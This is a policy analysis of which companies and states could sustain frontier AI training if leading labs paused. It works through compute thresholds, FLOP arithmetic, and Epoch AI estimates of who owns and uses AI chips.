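# How many companies and states could keep training frontier AI if the leaders stopped

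## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A limited number of companies train them, mostly in the United States and China. Researchers, politicians and some of these companies have discussed pausing that training so that safety work can catch up. But if one developer stops, others can carry on, so how much a pause would achieve depends on who the others are and whether they could keep going without the developers that stopped.

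Anthropic, one of the leading developers, published *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in June 2026. It describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, does a growing share of the work of building its successors. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing down. They wrote that a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions, and each lab would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Checking is hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that quietly continued could take the lead. A single lab could stop immediately, they wrote, but this would mainly change who the front-runner is. Anthropic expects that it would pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

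According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had a standing promise until February 2026 to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that it withdrew the promise because, if one careful company paused while the rest moved on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concedes in the same passage that this situation has not yet arisen. Around that time, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

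These parties have a stake in the argument, since a company that calls stopping alone pointless is also excusing itself from stopping. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing only the week before the June essay. Outsiders have agreed, but not always on independent grounds. A commentary in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, argued that one lab pausing would accomplish little, and cited Anthropic's sentence about the front-runner in support. Whether a lone pause might still do some good, for instance by slowing the companies that learn from the leader, is a separate dispute.

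Favaro and Clark also did not name the labs their argument depends on. Fortune presumed they meant OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, which are all American and so cannot be the full list if the labs have to be in several countries. Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations objected in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) that Anthropic's analysis never mentions China, and he thought a global pause was out of reach without China.

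### How developers make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a very large network of simple processing units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them, which researchers call weights or parameters. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages, two of which matter most here. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm corrects the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

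Post-training then turns this general base into something useful. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, or reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones, which is called reinforcement learning. Post-training used to take relatively little computing power. That has been changing, since much of the recent progress has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

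Before the final training run that produces a named model, a company tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. The computing power used for all of this, including the final run, is the company's R&D compute. Writing for Epoch AI, a group that tracks the industry's computing power, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs' share of that spending at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and at about 12% and 23% for two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax.

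That ratio strongly affects who could carry on. An actor with just enough computing power for one final training run could perhaps produce one model by copying what others had found to work. To sustain frontier training, meaning to produce one such model after another, it also needs computing power for experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that followers can skip many of these experiments because they learn from the leaders which ideas succeed. Their evidence covers only three companies, too few to show how large the saving is, and the saving would shrink once the leaders had stopped and there was less to learn from them.

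Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, takes the same kinds of chips as training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Anthropic leans much further toward R&D. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's listing prospectus that it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. A developer in a hurry could move chips from inference to training, but it would have to turn customers away. Its total stock of chips is therefore only a rough guide to how many it could use for a training run.

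### Chips, and who holds them

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that do many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most familiar, and Google and Amazon have their own designs, called TPUs and Trainium. A data center houses the chips, links them so that thousands can work on one model, and powers and cools them. Epoch AI estimates that, with overheads, a whole site draws roughly twice its chips' rated power.

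One arithmetic operation is one FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that went into it. Take Nvidia's H100 chip, which at its peak performs about 10^15 FLOP, a million billion, every second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. No real run keeps the chips that busy. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% of peak speed during pre-training, on a close relative of the H100. At 30%, then, 100,000 of these chips working for 90 days get through

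100,000 × (0.3 × 10^15) × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Half as many chips would reach the same total in 180 days. Whether a run of this size counts as frontier depends on the threshold, but the arithmetic is the same for any size.

Since companies own a mixture of chips, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is a little crude because it counts only peak speed. Nvidia's H800, for example, has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly, both within its own memory and between chips, so Denain and Wu assumed a lower working efficiency for it. Two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore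 differ noticeably in how fast they can train a model.

The owner of compute is whoever holds the chips, and the user is whoever runs work on them. Often these are different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent the rest from cloud providers. Some of these providers are hyperscalers, the largest data center companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, though Meta has no cloud business of its own), and others are newer specialists such as CoreWeave. Renting spares a young company from financing and building data centers, but it can also commit the company to large future payments. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, Kahn reports, and must pay much of that even if its customers use little. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the same prospectus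 also includes plans for Anthropic's own data centers.

One lab can own a data center that another lab uses. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis owned by its direct competitor SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A table of compute by owner would list those chips under SpaceXAI, and a table by user would list them under Anthropic, so adding the two tables together would count them twice. If Anthropic stopped training, the data center would still be there, and SpaceXAI or another tenant could eventually take over the chips. Labs inside large companies raise a similar problem. Google owns far more compute than Google DeepMind can use, because Google rents out a large part of it and needs more for its own products.

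An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers send their requests to it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on an index of cyber capabilities, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a halt would leave every downloaded copy in use. Having the weights is still far from enough to train the next model, which takes everything described above. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is not enough either. It is cheap and can work with as few as 1,000 examples, but the *International AI Safety Report* concludes that it cannot directly push the frontier forward because it needs a stronger model to begin with.

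### What an actor needs in order to continue

In this report, an actor is a company or state that can decide on a training run and complete it. The count covers every actor able to continue, including those that would choose not to and those that might continue in secret.

An actor needs four things: chips in working data centers with enough power, money, people who know how to run training at this scale, and independence from whoever has stopped. The 90-day run above takes 216 million chip-hours, which would cost about $320 million to $650 million at the rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume. If final runs make up a tenth to a quarter of R&D compute spending, as at their three companies, the full computing bill is roughly four to ten times as high, before salaries. People with the necessary skills are scarce. A developer may also look self-sufficient while it rents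 its chips from a company that is about to stop, distils its models from a competitor's, or builds on open weights that another firm publishes. The *International AI Safety Report* also lists data among the requirements. This count can include data under the other headings, since developers collect much of it from the internet, pay people to label and prepare it, and increasingly generate the rest with existing models.

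Three grades describe how far an actor meets these conditions. An actor is *able alone* if it has what it needs now. It is *able on others' terms* if it has what it needs only while someone else keeps supplying it. A developer that rents all its chips is in this grade however many it rents, because the company renting them out could later join the halt or come under government orders. An actor is *able later* if it could meet the conditions after a delay, and this grade means little unless the length of the delay is stated. Nearly every developer relies on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for advanced chips, so the first grade would be almost empty if it required a secure supply of future chips. It makes more sense to judge an actor by the chips it already holds than by those it will want some years from now.

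Who remains also depends on who has stopped. Five halt cases cover the range, each wider than the one before:

1. one leading lab;
2. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind;
3. those three plus Meta and SpaceXAI;
4. all American companies;
5. all American and Chinese companies.

The first is the unilateral pause that Anthropic thinks would achieve little. The next two follow the ranking by compute. Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025 put OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic ahead of Meta and SpaceXAI. An American law could bring about the fourth. The fifth would probably require an agreement between the two governments, and it comes closest to the multi-country pause that Favaro and Clark described. In all five, the group stops its own frontier training. Its members would decide separately whether to stop renting out chips too, which would be a very large decision for Google in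 particular because its cloud customers include other frontier labs.

The number of actors that could continue depends on the bar, the halt case and the time allowed. More actors can meet a lower bar. A wider halt removes actors and may also cut off those that remain from their suppliers. With more time, an actor can make do with fewer chips, as the 180-day version of the run shows, and it can buy more chips or build a data center. But the largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that has less data on closed models after early 2025. At that rate, if an actor needed two years to prepare, the largest runs would by then be 16 to 25 times as large as when it started. If the companies behind those runs have stopped, growth may well slow, and the actor would have much less catching up to do.

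## Deciding what counts as a frontier-scale training run

The threshold for a frontier-scale run could sensibly be a fixed number of FLOP, a distance from the largest run so far, or the compute a developer uses for R&D in a year.

Governments have used fixed compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and a framework that the Biden administration issued in its last days used 10^26. A developer can work out before a run starts whether it will cross a fixed threshold, and the threshold doesn't depend on what other developers do. But fixed thresholds go out of date quickly. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre at the time could complete more than 20 runs of that size a month, or about one every day and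 a half. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

A threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run so far rises as runs grow, unlike a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found that about 90% of the compute used for the known models of 2023 went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. The factor of ten is arbitrary, but it seems to capture most of what matters. Applying the threshold requires knowing the size of the largest run, and developers often don't disclose enough to tell. If the leaders all stop, the threshold also stops rising.

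Of the three measures, yearly R&D compute comes closest to what an actor needs to keep training rather than train once. It is also the hardest to observe, because companies seldom publish it before they go public.

### From chips to FLOP

The size of a run follows from four quantities:

run size = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful training computation. The earlier example of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, used 30%. At 35%, the same chips would perform about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and a 10^27 FLOP run would need about 370,000 of them to finish in 90 days.

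The 35% figure is the top of Denain and Wu's range for chip utilization in pre-training. At 15%, the bottom of the range, the 10^27 run would need about 860,000 chips. Utilization is lower in reinforcement learning because the model spends much of the time generating answers. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% for it in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix, so neither range is very reliable. As post-training takes a larger share of the work, a developer will need more chips for the same number of FLOP.

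The precision of the arithmetic changes the number of chips needed by another factor of about two. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones, and an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit. The example uses the 16-bit speed of 10^15 operations per second. H100-equivalents use the 8-bit speed, which is 1.979 × 10^15 for an H100 according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A developer that trains in 8-bit could therefore reach 10^27 operations with about 190,000 H100s. The ratio between the two speeds also varies by chip. It is much higher for Nvidia's Rubin generation than for earlier chips, so H100-equivalents will overstate a Rubin fleet's capacity for 16-bit training.

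Only one model in Denain and Wu's sample, MiniMax-M2, used 8-bit training, but a commenter under the essay *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) thinks 8-bit is now probably the norm for pre-training at the frontier. Because it is unclear which format developers use, any conversion from H100-equivalents to run size could be off by a factor of two, even before accounting for uncertainty about utilisation.

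### The largest runs of 2026

A tenfold band is measured from the largest run, and for 2026 the estimates of that run's size come from outsiders. Epoch AI's overview of its findings lists SpaceXAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That figure is probably out of date, since the same overview lists a site in New Carlisle as the largest known AI data center, while a November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 first.

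*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), a LessWrong post by Vladimir Nesov, gives a higher estimate of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest pre-training runs of 2026. Nesov thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 was probably one of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 possibly another.

The comment on *My picture of the present in AI* that favours 8-bit training shows how to calculate a figure like this. It starts from a guess that each leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of compute in late 2025, for all purposes. If 300 megawatts of that went to a single run, it would power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit, those chips would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. The agreement with Nesov's essay is weak confirmation, because other commenters address this one as Vladimir and it is very likely Nesov.

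The share of power, the precision, the utilisation and the duration are all educated guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. The same 200,000 chips would perform only about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP if they trained in 16-bit at 30% utilisation, but 2.5 × 10^27 if they ran for six months with the commenter's other assumptions unchanged.

Some evidence suggests the true maximum is at the upper end. SpaceX said in its listing prospectus in May, quoted in Willison (2026), that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2, though the quoted passage gave no run size. Nesov also wrote before GPT-6 came out. And Epoch AI's growth rate of about fivefold a year, applied to the 4.6 × 10^26 it estimates for Grok 3 in February 2025, would give 2.3 × 10^27 a year later. Still, 10^27 is a reasonable round number for the largest runs of 2026, though the true figure could be half that or several times more.

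Compute thresholds don't measure how good a model is, so a company or state could pass any FLOP threshold and still end up with a mediocre model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more pre-training than any model before it, yet was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. Model design also matters. Some networks use only a fraction of their weights for each piece of text, and Nesov estimates that using one in eight is worth about as much as tripling the compute.

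### What the final run leaves out

Everything so far concerns the final run, which was only about a tenth to a quarter of R&D compute spending at the three companies Denain and Wu studied. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million in a twelve-month period and MiniMax $141 million.

The two Chinese totals come from the companies' own listing documents. For the final runs, Denain and Wu reversed the formula, converting each model's estimated FLOP to chip-hours and then to dollars. They compared each year's spending with the models released one quarter later, because companies spend the money before release.

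MiniMax's ratio is the least certain. About 40% of its final-run total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the final runs' share of total spending drops from 22.6% to about 12%, close to the other two companies. That overcorrects, because total spending still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed figure covers only fees to cloud providers, not hardware it owns.

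These are also shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP, because experiments fail, wait in queues and leave chips idle. Spending is still the better guide to how many chips an actor needs, because idle chips have to be rented too.

A developer's final training run can shrink while its total compute use grows, so looking only at final runs can make it seem to be cutting back. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* finds that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall once experiments are included, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

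Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Two forecasts of how many models would cross the line

In spring 2025, two groups forecast how many models would pass these thresholds. Their methods differ, but both used Epoch AI's database of notable models, so its gaps affect both forecasts.

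Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the compute of the largest training run by projecting spending on the biggest cluster, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then distributes the other models below that maximum in the pattern seen since 2010 and counts how many exceed a given threshold. Its central forecast was 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

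The range around that is wide. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls at $30 billion for the largest cluster and only three models a year come near the frontier, and 528 if investors spend $1 trillion on one cluster and more than 50 models come near the frontier. Epoch AI cut the investment assumptions in the central and high cases because the first versions implied an unreasonable amount of electricity by 2030.

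Kumar and Manning start instead from the total compute used for all AI work, which they assume grows about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They allocate 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times as large got roughly ten times as much compute in total.

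"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" projects that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81, and that 103 to 306 will exceed 10^25. The yearly count is much more stable under a relative threshold. The median forecast for models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, although the range is 6 to 35.

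The number of known models above 10^26 FLOP appears to be falling short of the forecasts. At the time, Kumar and Manning counted two public models above that threshold. Epoch AI's list of large models, which ends in mid-2025, also has two with an estimate that high, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4 brings the total to three, and Nesov's candidates for 2026 would bring it to five, compared with a forecast of 10 for the start of that year and 30 for the end.

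The count falls well short of the forecast mostly because it includes only the models whose compute outsiders have managed to estimate. Epoch AI's list has no figure for several large models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and it ends before the big releases of late 2026. Its estimates based on a model's test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The one good reason to suspect that the 2026 forecast was too high is that OpenAI put its extra compute in 2025 into experiments rather than a larger final run. It is uncertain whether there will be 30 such models by January 2027, and the forecasts for 2028 and 2030 have not yet been tested.

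The relative forecast does better, as far as anyone can check. On the mid-2025 list, six models have compute estimates within a factor of ten of Grok 3's. Gemini Ultra dates from 2023, and the other five are from 2025: Grok 3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Five models in about half a year is consistent with the forecast of 6 to 35, especially since the count omits Google's 2025 models, which have no estimates.

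### Why models are not developers

The five models from 2025 come from four companies, and the gap between the number of models and the number of developers grows at lower compute thresholds. Epoch AI's list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half. The other nine developers are Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. If each developer trained two large models a year, Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16 models would come from seven or eight developers.

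The list can also be too short. Epoch AI searched Microsoft's releases because it knew Microsoft had enough hardware for large-scale training, but no Microsoft model is on the list. Such an actor matters a lot if the leaders stop, and a count of past models misses it.

Kumar and Manning relate the number of developers who can work at the largest scale to the largest run's share of all the compute that goes into the year's released models. If that share is half, at most two developers can work at that scale. If it is 5%, there is room for twenty, in theory. Their forecast lets the share vary because they expected more developers to join. A count of models alone doesn't show whether twenty developers released one each or two released ten each.

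### The bar for the count

From here on, a frontier-scale training run means one that uses at least 10^26 FLOP, about a tenth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2026. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a run at that threshold takes roughly 37,000 H100s for 90 days.

To be counted, an actor must be able to sustain training beyond a single run. A 10^26 FLOP run spread over a year takes the equivalent of about 9,000 H100s working full time. If the actor makes one such run a year, multiplying by Denain and Wu's ratios gives 40,000 to 94,000 H100s in constant use for R&D. The upper figure, which uses OpenAI's ratio, is the better guide because an actor that continues after the leaders stop will have fewer of their results to copy. Rounded up, the threshold is 100,000 H100-equivalents available for R&D.

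The same arithmetic for a tenfold lower and a tenfold higher bar:

| Final run | H100s for a 90-day run | H100s on R&D all year, one run a year | Developers at or above it by mid-2025, on Epoch AI's numerical estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,700 | 4,000 to 9,400 | 12 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 37,000 | 40,000 to 94,000 | 2 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 370,000 | 400,000 to 940,000 | 0 |

A dozen developers, including an oil company, had completed training runs of 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Such a run needs only 3,700 chips, so the number able to do one now must be well above twelve, and almost no partial halt would make a difference at that threshold. At 10^27 FLOP, the candidates for a run in 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps SpaceXAI. Any other actor would need several hundred thousand chips to join them.

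The 10^26 threshold, a tenth of the largest run, has to rise in some of the halt cases. If all American and Chinese companies stopped, the largest run would stay the same size and so would the threshold. If only one lab stopped, the rest would presumably keep scaling, and at four- to fivefold growth a year the threshold would reach 4 to 5 × 10^26 within twelve months. An actor that only just qualifies today would then need four or five times as many chips to still qualify.

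## Counting the chips: who owns them and who uses them

An actor needs about 100,000 H100-equivalents for R&D to keep training frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, enough in theory for about 200 such actors. The actual number depends on who holds the chips and what they are already used for, and hardly any company publishes either. Most of the public figures are Epoch AI's estimates, based on company accounts, analysts' reports and power capacity. Its newest breakdowns by company are for December 2025, so they are almost a year old.

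### How Epoch AI works out who owns what

Estimates of who owns the chips start with sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have each delivered, using revenue, average prices and whatever counts the companies disclose. Most of its ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central figure. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the data records that in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed volumes, Epoch cut its estimate for the Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million. A Trainium2 is worth about two thirds of an H100, so the correction removed roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI's whole fleet.

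Nvidia's chips make up most of the total and go to many buyers. Nvidia regularly tells investors that about half of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, and financial analysts have estimated how that half is divided. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reconciles Nvidia's statements with the analysts' estimates and gives 2025 shares of about 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% for Oracle.

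Epoch AI adjusted some of these estimates by hand. The analysts had put Meta's share at about 11%, but Epoch AI raised it because the portion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would otherwise have fallen in 2025, when AI was presumably driving the growth in that spending. Epoch AI also assumes that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less per chip than other buyers, which gives them 3 to 6% more chips than their share of revenue would imply.

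Epoch AI uses different methods for other owners. It credits Google's and Amazon's own chips to the companies that designed them, and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers. For SpaceXAI, it adds up the capacity of the two Colossus data centers. CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist cloud companies (often called neoclouds), reports its power capacity every quarter. This capacity converts to about 780,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, or 850,000 including chips it had bought but not yet switched on. As a check, the estimated fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion in rent that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

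Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the uncertain inputs. The simulation draws a value for each input, such as the price per chip or a customer's share of sales, from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Epoch publishes the median result as its estimate and the middle 90% of results as its range. This method correctly carries the uncertainty in the inputs through to the result, but people still choose the plausible ranges, with some guesswork.

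### The owners

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, while Meta owned about 2.3 million. Google leads Microsoft, Meta and Amazon because of the TPUs it designs itself.

An earlier Epoch AI figure, still in circulation, puts the five companies' share at about two thirds, up from about 60%. It is probably lower than the current 71% because of a double count. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data records that until 15 April 2026 Epoch AI also counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under "Other", which made the world total about a million too high. The hyperscalers' 14.2 million chips are 71% of 20 million but only 68% of 21 million, so the correction accounts for nearly all of the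 change. Two weeks later Epoch AI added a separate estimate of chips smuggled into China. That shouldn't have affected the hyperscalers' share, since Epoch AI assumed that none of those chips came out of their purchases.

There is no newer figure for the share because Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026, for which the data weren't final. The share may have slipped a little since the last figure, because Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January. Epoch AI has also credited every TPU to Google until now, but Anthropic planned to buy a large number for itself in 2026. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before.

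Ownership is much less clear outside the named owners. Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute, over 3 million H100-equivalents, belongs to owners grouped as "Other". Dozens of neoclouds may own most of it. Another part is what Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI", national projects that governments promote and companies usually own. These brought in 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Tesla reported the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training in September 2025. That would exceed the 100,000 threshold, though Tesla uses them mostly for self-driving cars.

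The number of smuggled chips is the least certain part of the count. Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 that Chinese customers have bought officially from Nvidia since 2022. Trade records also suggest that the traffic is large. Over those two years, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The sales data also leave out smaller chip makers and Nvidia's unsold inventory. They don't subtract retired chips, but this matters little because the total stock tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old.

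### The users

Ownership says little about who trains models, because labs rent. In September 2026 Epoch AI published its first systematic estimates of how much compute five American labs use for research, training and inference together:

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
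| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's number is among the better supported because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, which gives about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or about 1.7 million in total. Dividing OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 by rental prices gives 1.64 million. The two methods share few inputs, so their agreement is reassuring.

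Anthropic has published no such power figure, and the starting point is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put its competitor at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI uses a median of 1,380 megawatts and supposes that a little over half of that powers Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computing per watt than the Nvidia chips and TPUs in the rest of the fleet:

1,380 × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

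The bracket is the average number of H100-equivalents per megawatt. The memo comes from a competitor, so it may be unreliable. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute as OpenAI in 2025, but the memo puts its power at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip. Two Amazon sites suggest a minimum for Anthropic's capacity. A campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses held about 200,000.

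The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide for a different reason. Epoch AI knows roughly what Google and Meta own, but it has to guess how much of that goes to their frontier labs. Google has said that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and that half includes some customers' use of its Gemini models. The rest covers DeepMind and the systems behind search and advertising. Epoch AI can't tell how much of DeepMind's work supports those other products, so the line between them would be unclear even with perfect data.

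The labs' totals are not fully comparable. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI counts the chips they use to do so for Anthropic, which pays for them, but not for OpenAI, which didn't. Including Microsoft's chips that run OpenAI models might raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%. The list covers only five labs because that is as far as Epoch AI's research had got. It leaves out Chinese developers and the labs inside Microsoft and Amazon.

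### Adding owners to users

The two sets of estimates overlap because one counts chips by owner and the other by user. Adding the hyperscalers' 14.2 million to the five labs' 6.1 million gives 20.3 million, which is more than Epoch AI's world total, even before counting CoreWeave, China or anyone else.

Like Colossus 1, the Indiana campus appears in both counts, since its 470,000 H100-equivalents are part of Amazon's fleet and about 40% of Anthropic's. Sometimes a third company is involved. Microsoft rents some of its compute from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers, so a single chip could count toward CoreWeave's holdings, Microsoft's cloud and a lab's R&D. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a tracker run by an investment firm, avoids this by counting each cluster once, under its operator. That works for a total, but it doesn't show which labs have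 enough chips to train. Answering that requires subtracting the labs' use from the world total.

### What lies outside the five labs

The world total has to shrink first, because a chip that has left the factory isn't yet running. If installation takes a quarter of a year, the chips operating at the end of 2025 were the ones sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100-equivalents. The headroom, meaning the compute that the five labs don't use, is then

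16.0 million − 6.1 million ≈ 9.9 million H100-equivalents.

That equals 16 fleets the size of SpaceXAI's, the smallest of the five, or almost 100 fleets that just meet the bar of 100,000.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If chips take two quarters to install, only about 12 million were operating, which leaves 5.9 million, or between nine and ten fleets the size of SpaceXAI's. Also using the top of every lab's range leaves 3.2 million, about five fleets. A short installation delay and the bottom of every range leave nearly 12 million, or 19 fleets. Neither extreme is likely, because five separate estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction.

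Even the low figure is large, but these chips already have owners and customers, and at least half of them probably belong to the hyperscalers. If the five companies also held 71% of the operating chips, they had about 11.4 million. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's lab drew everything they used from those fleets, about 5.9 million chips would remain, or three fifths of the headroom. The hyperscalers' boards would decide whether anyone else could train on them.

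Much of that compute runs the hyperscalers' own products. Meta and Google use recommendation systems to choose ads, posts and videos. Many of these systems are now large models similar in type to chatbots. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes these systems as highly lucrative, and both companies credit AI with recent growth in advertising. Meta used about half of its compute for recommendations, according to estimates from mid-2025. It could move those chips to training, and it did shift toward frontier AI late that year, but every chip it moved would reduce its advertising revenue.

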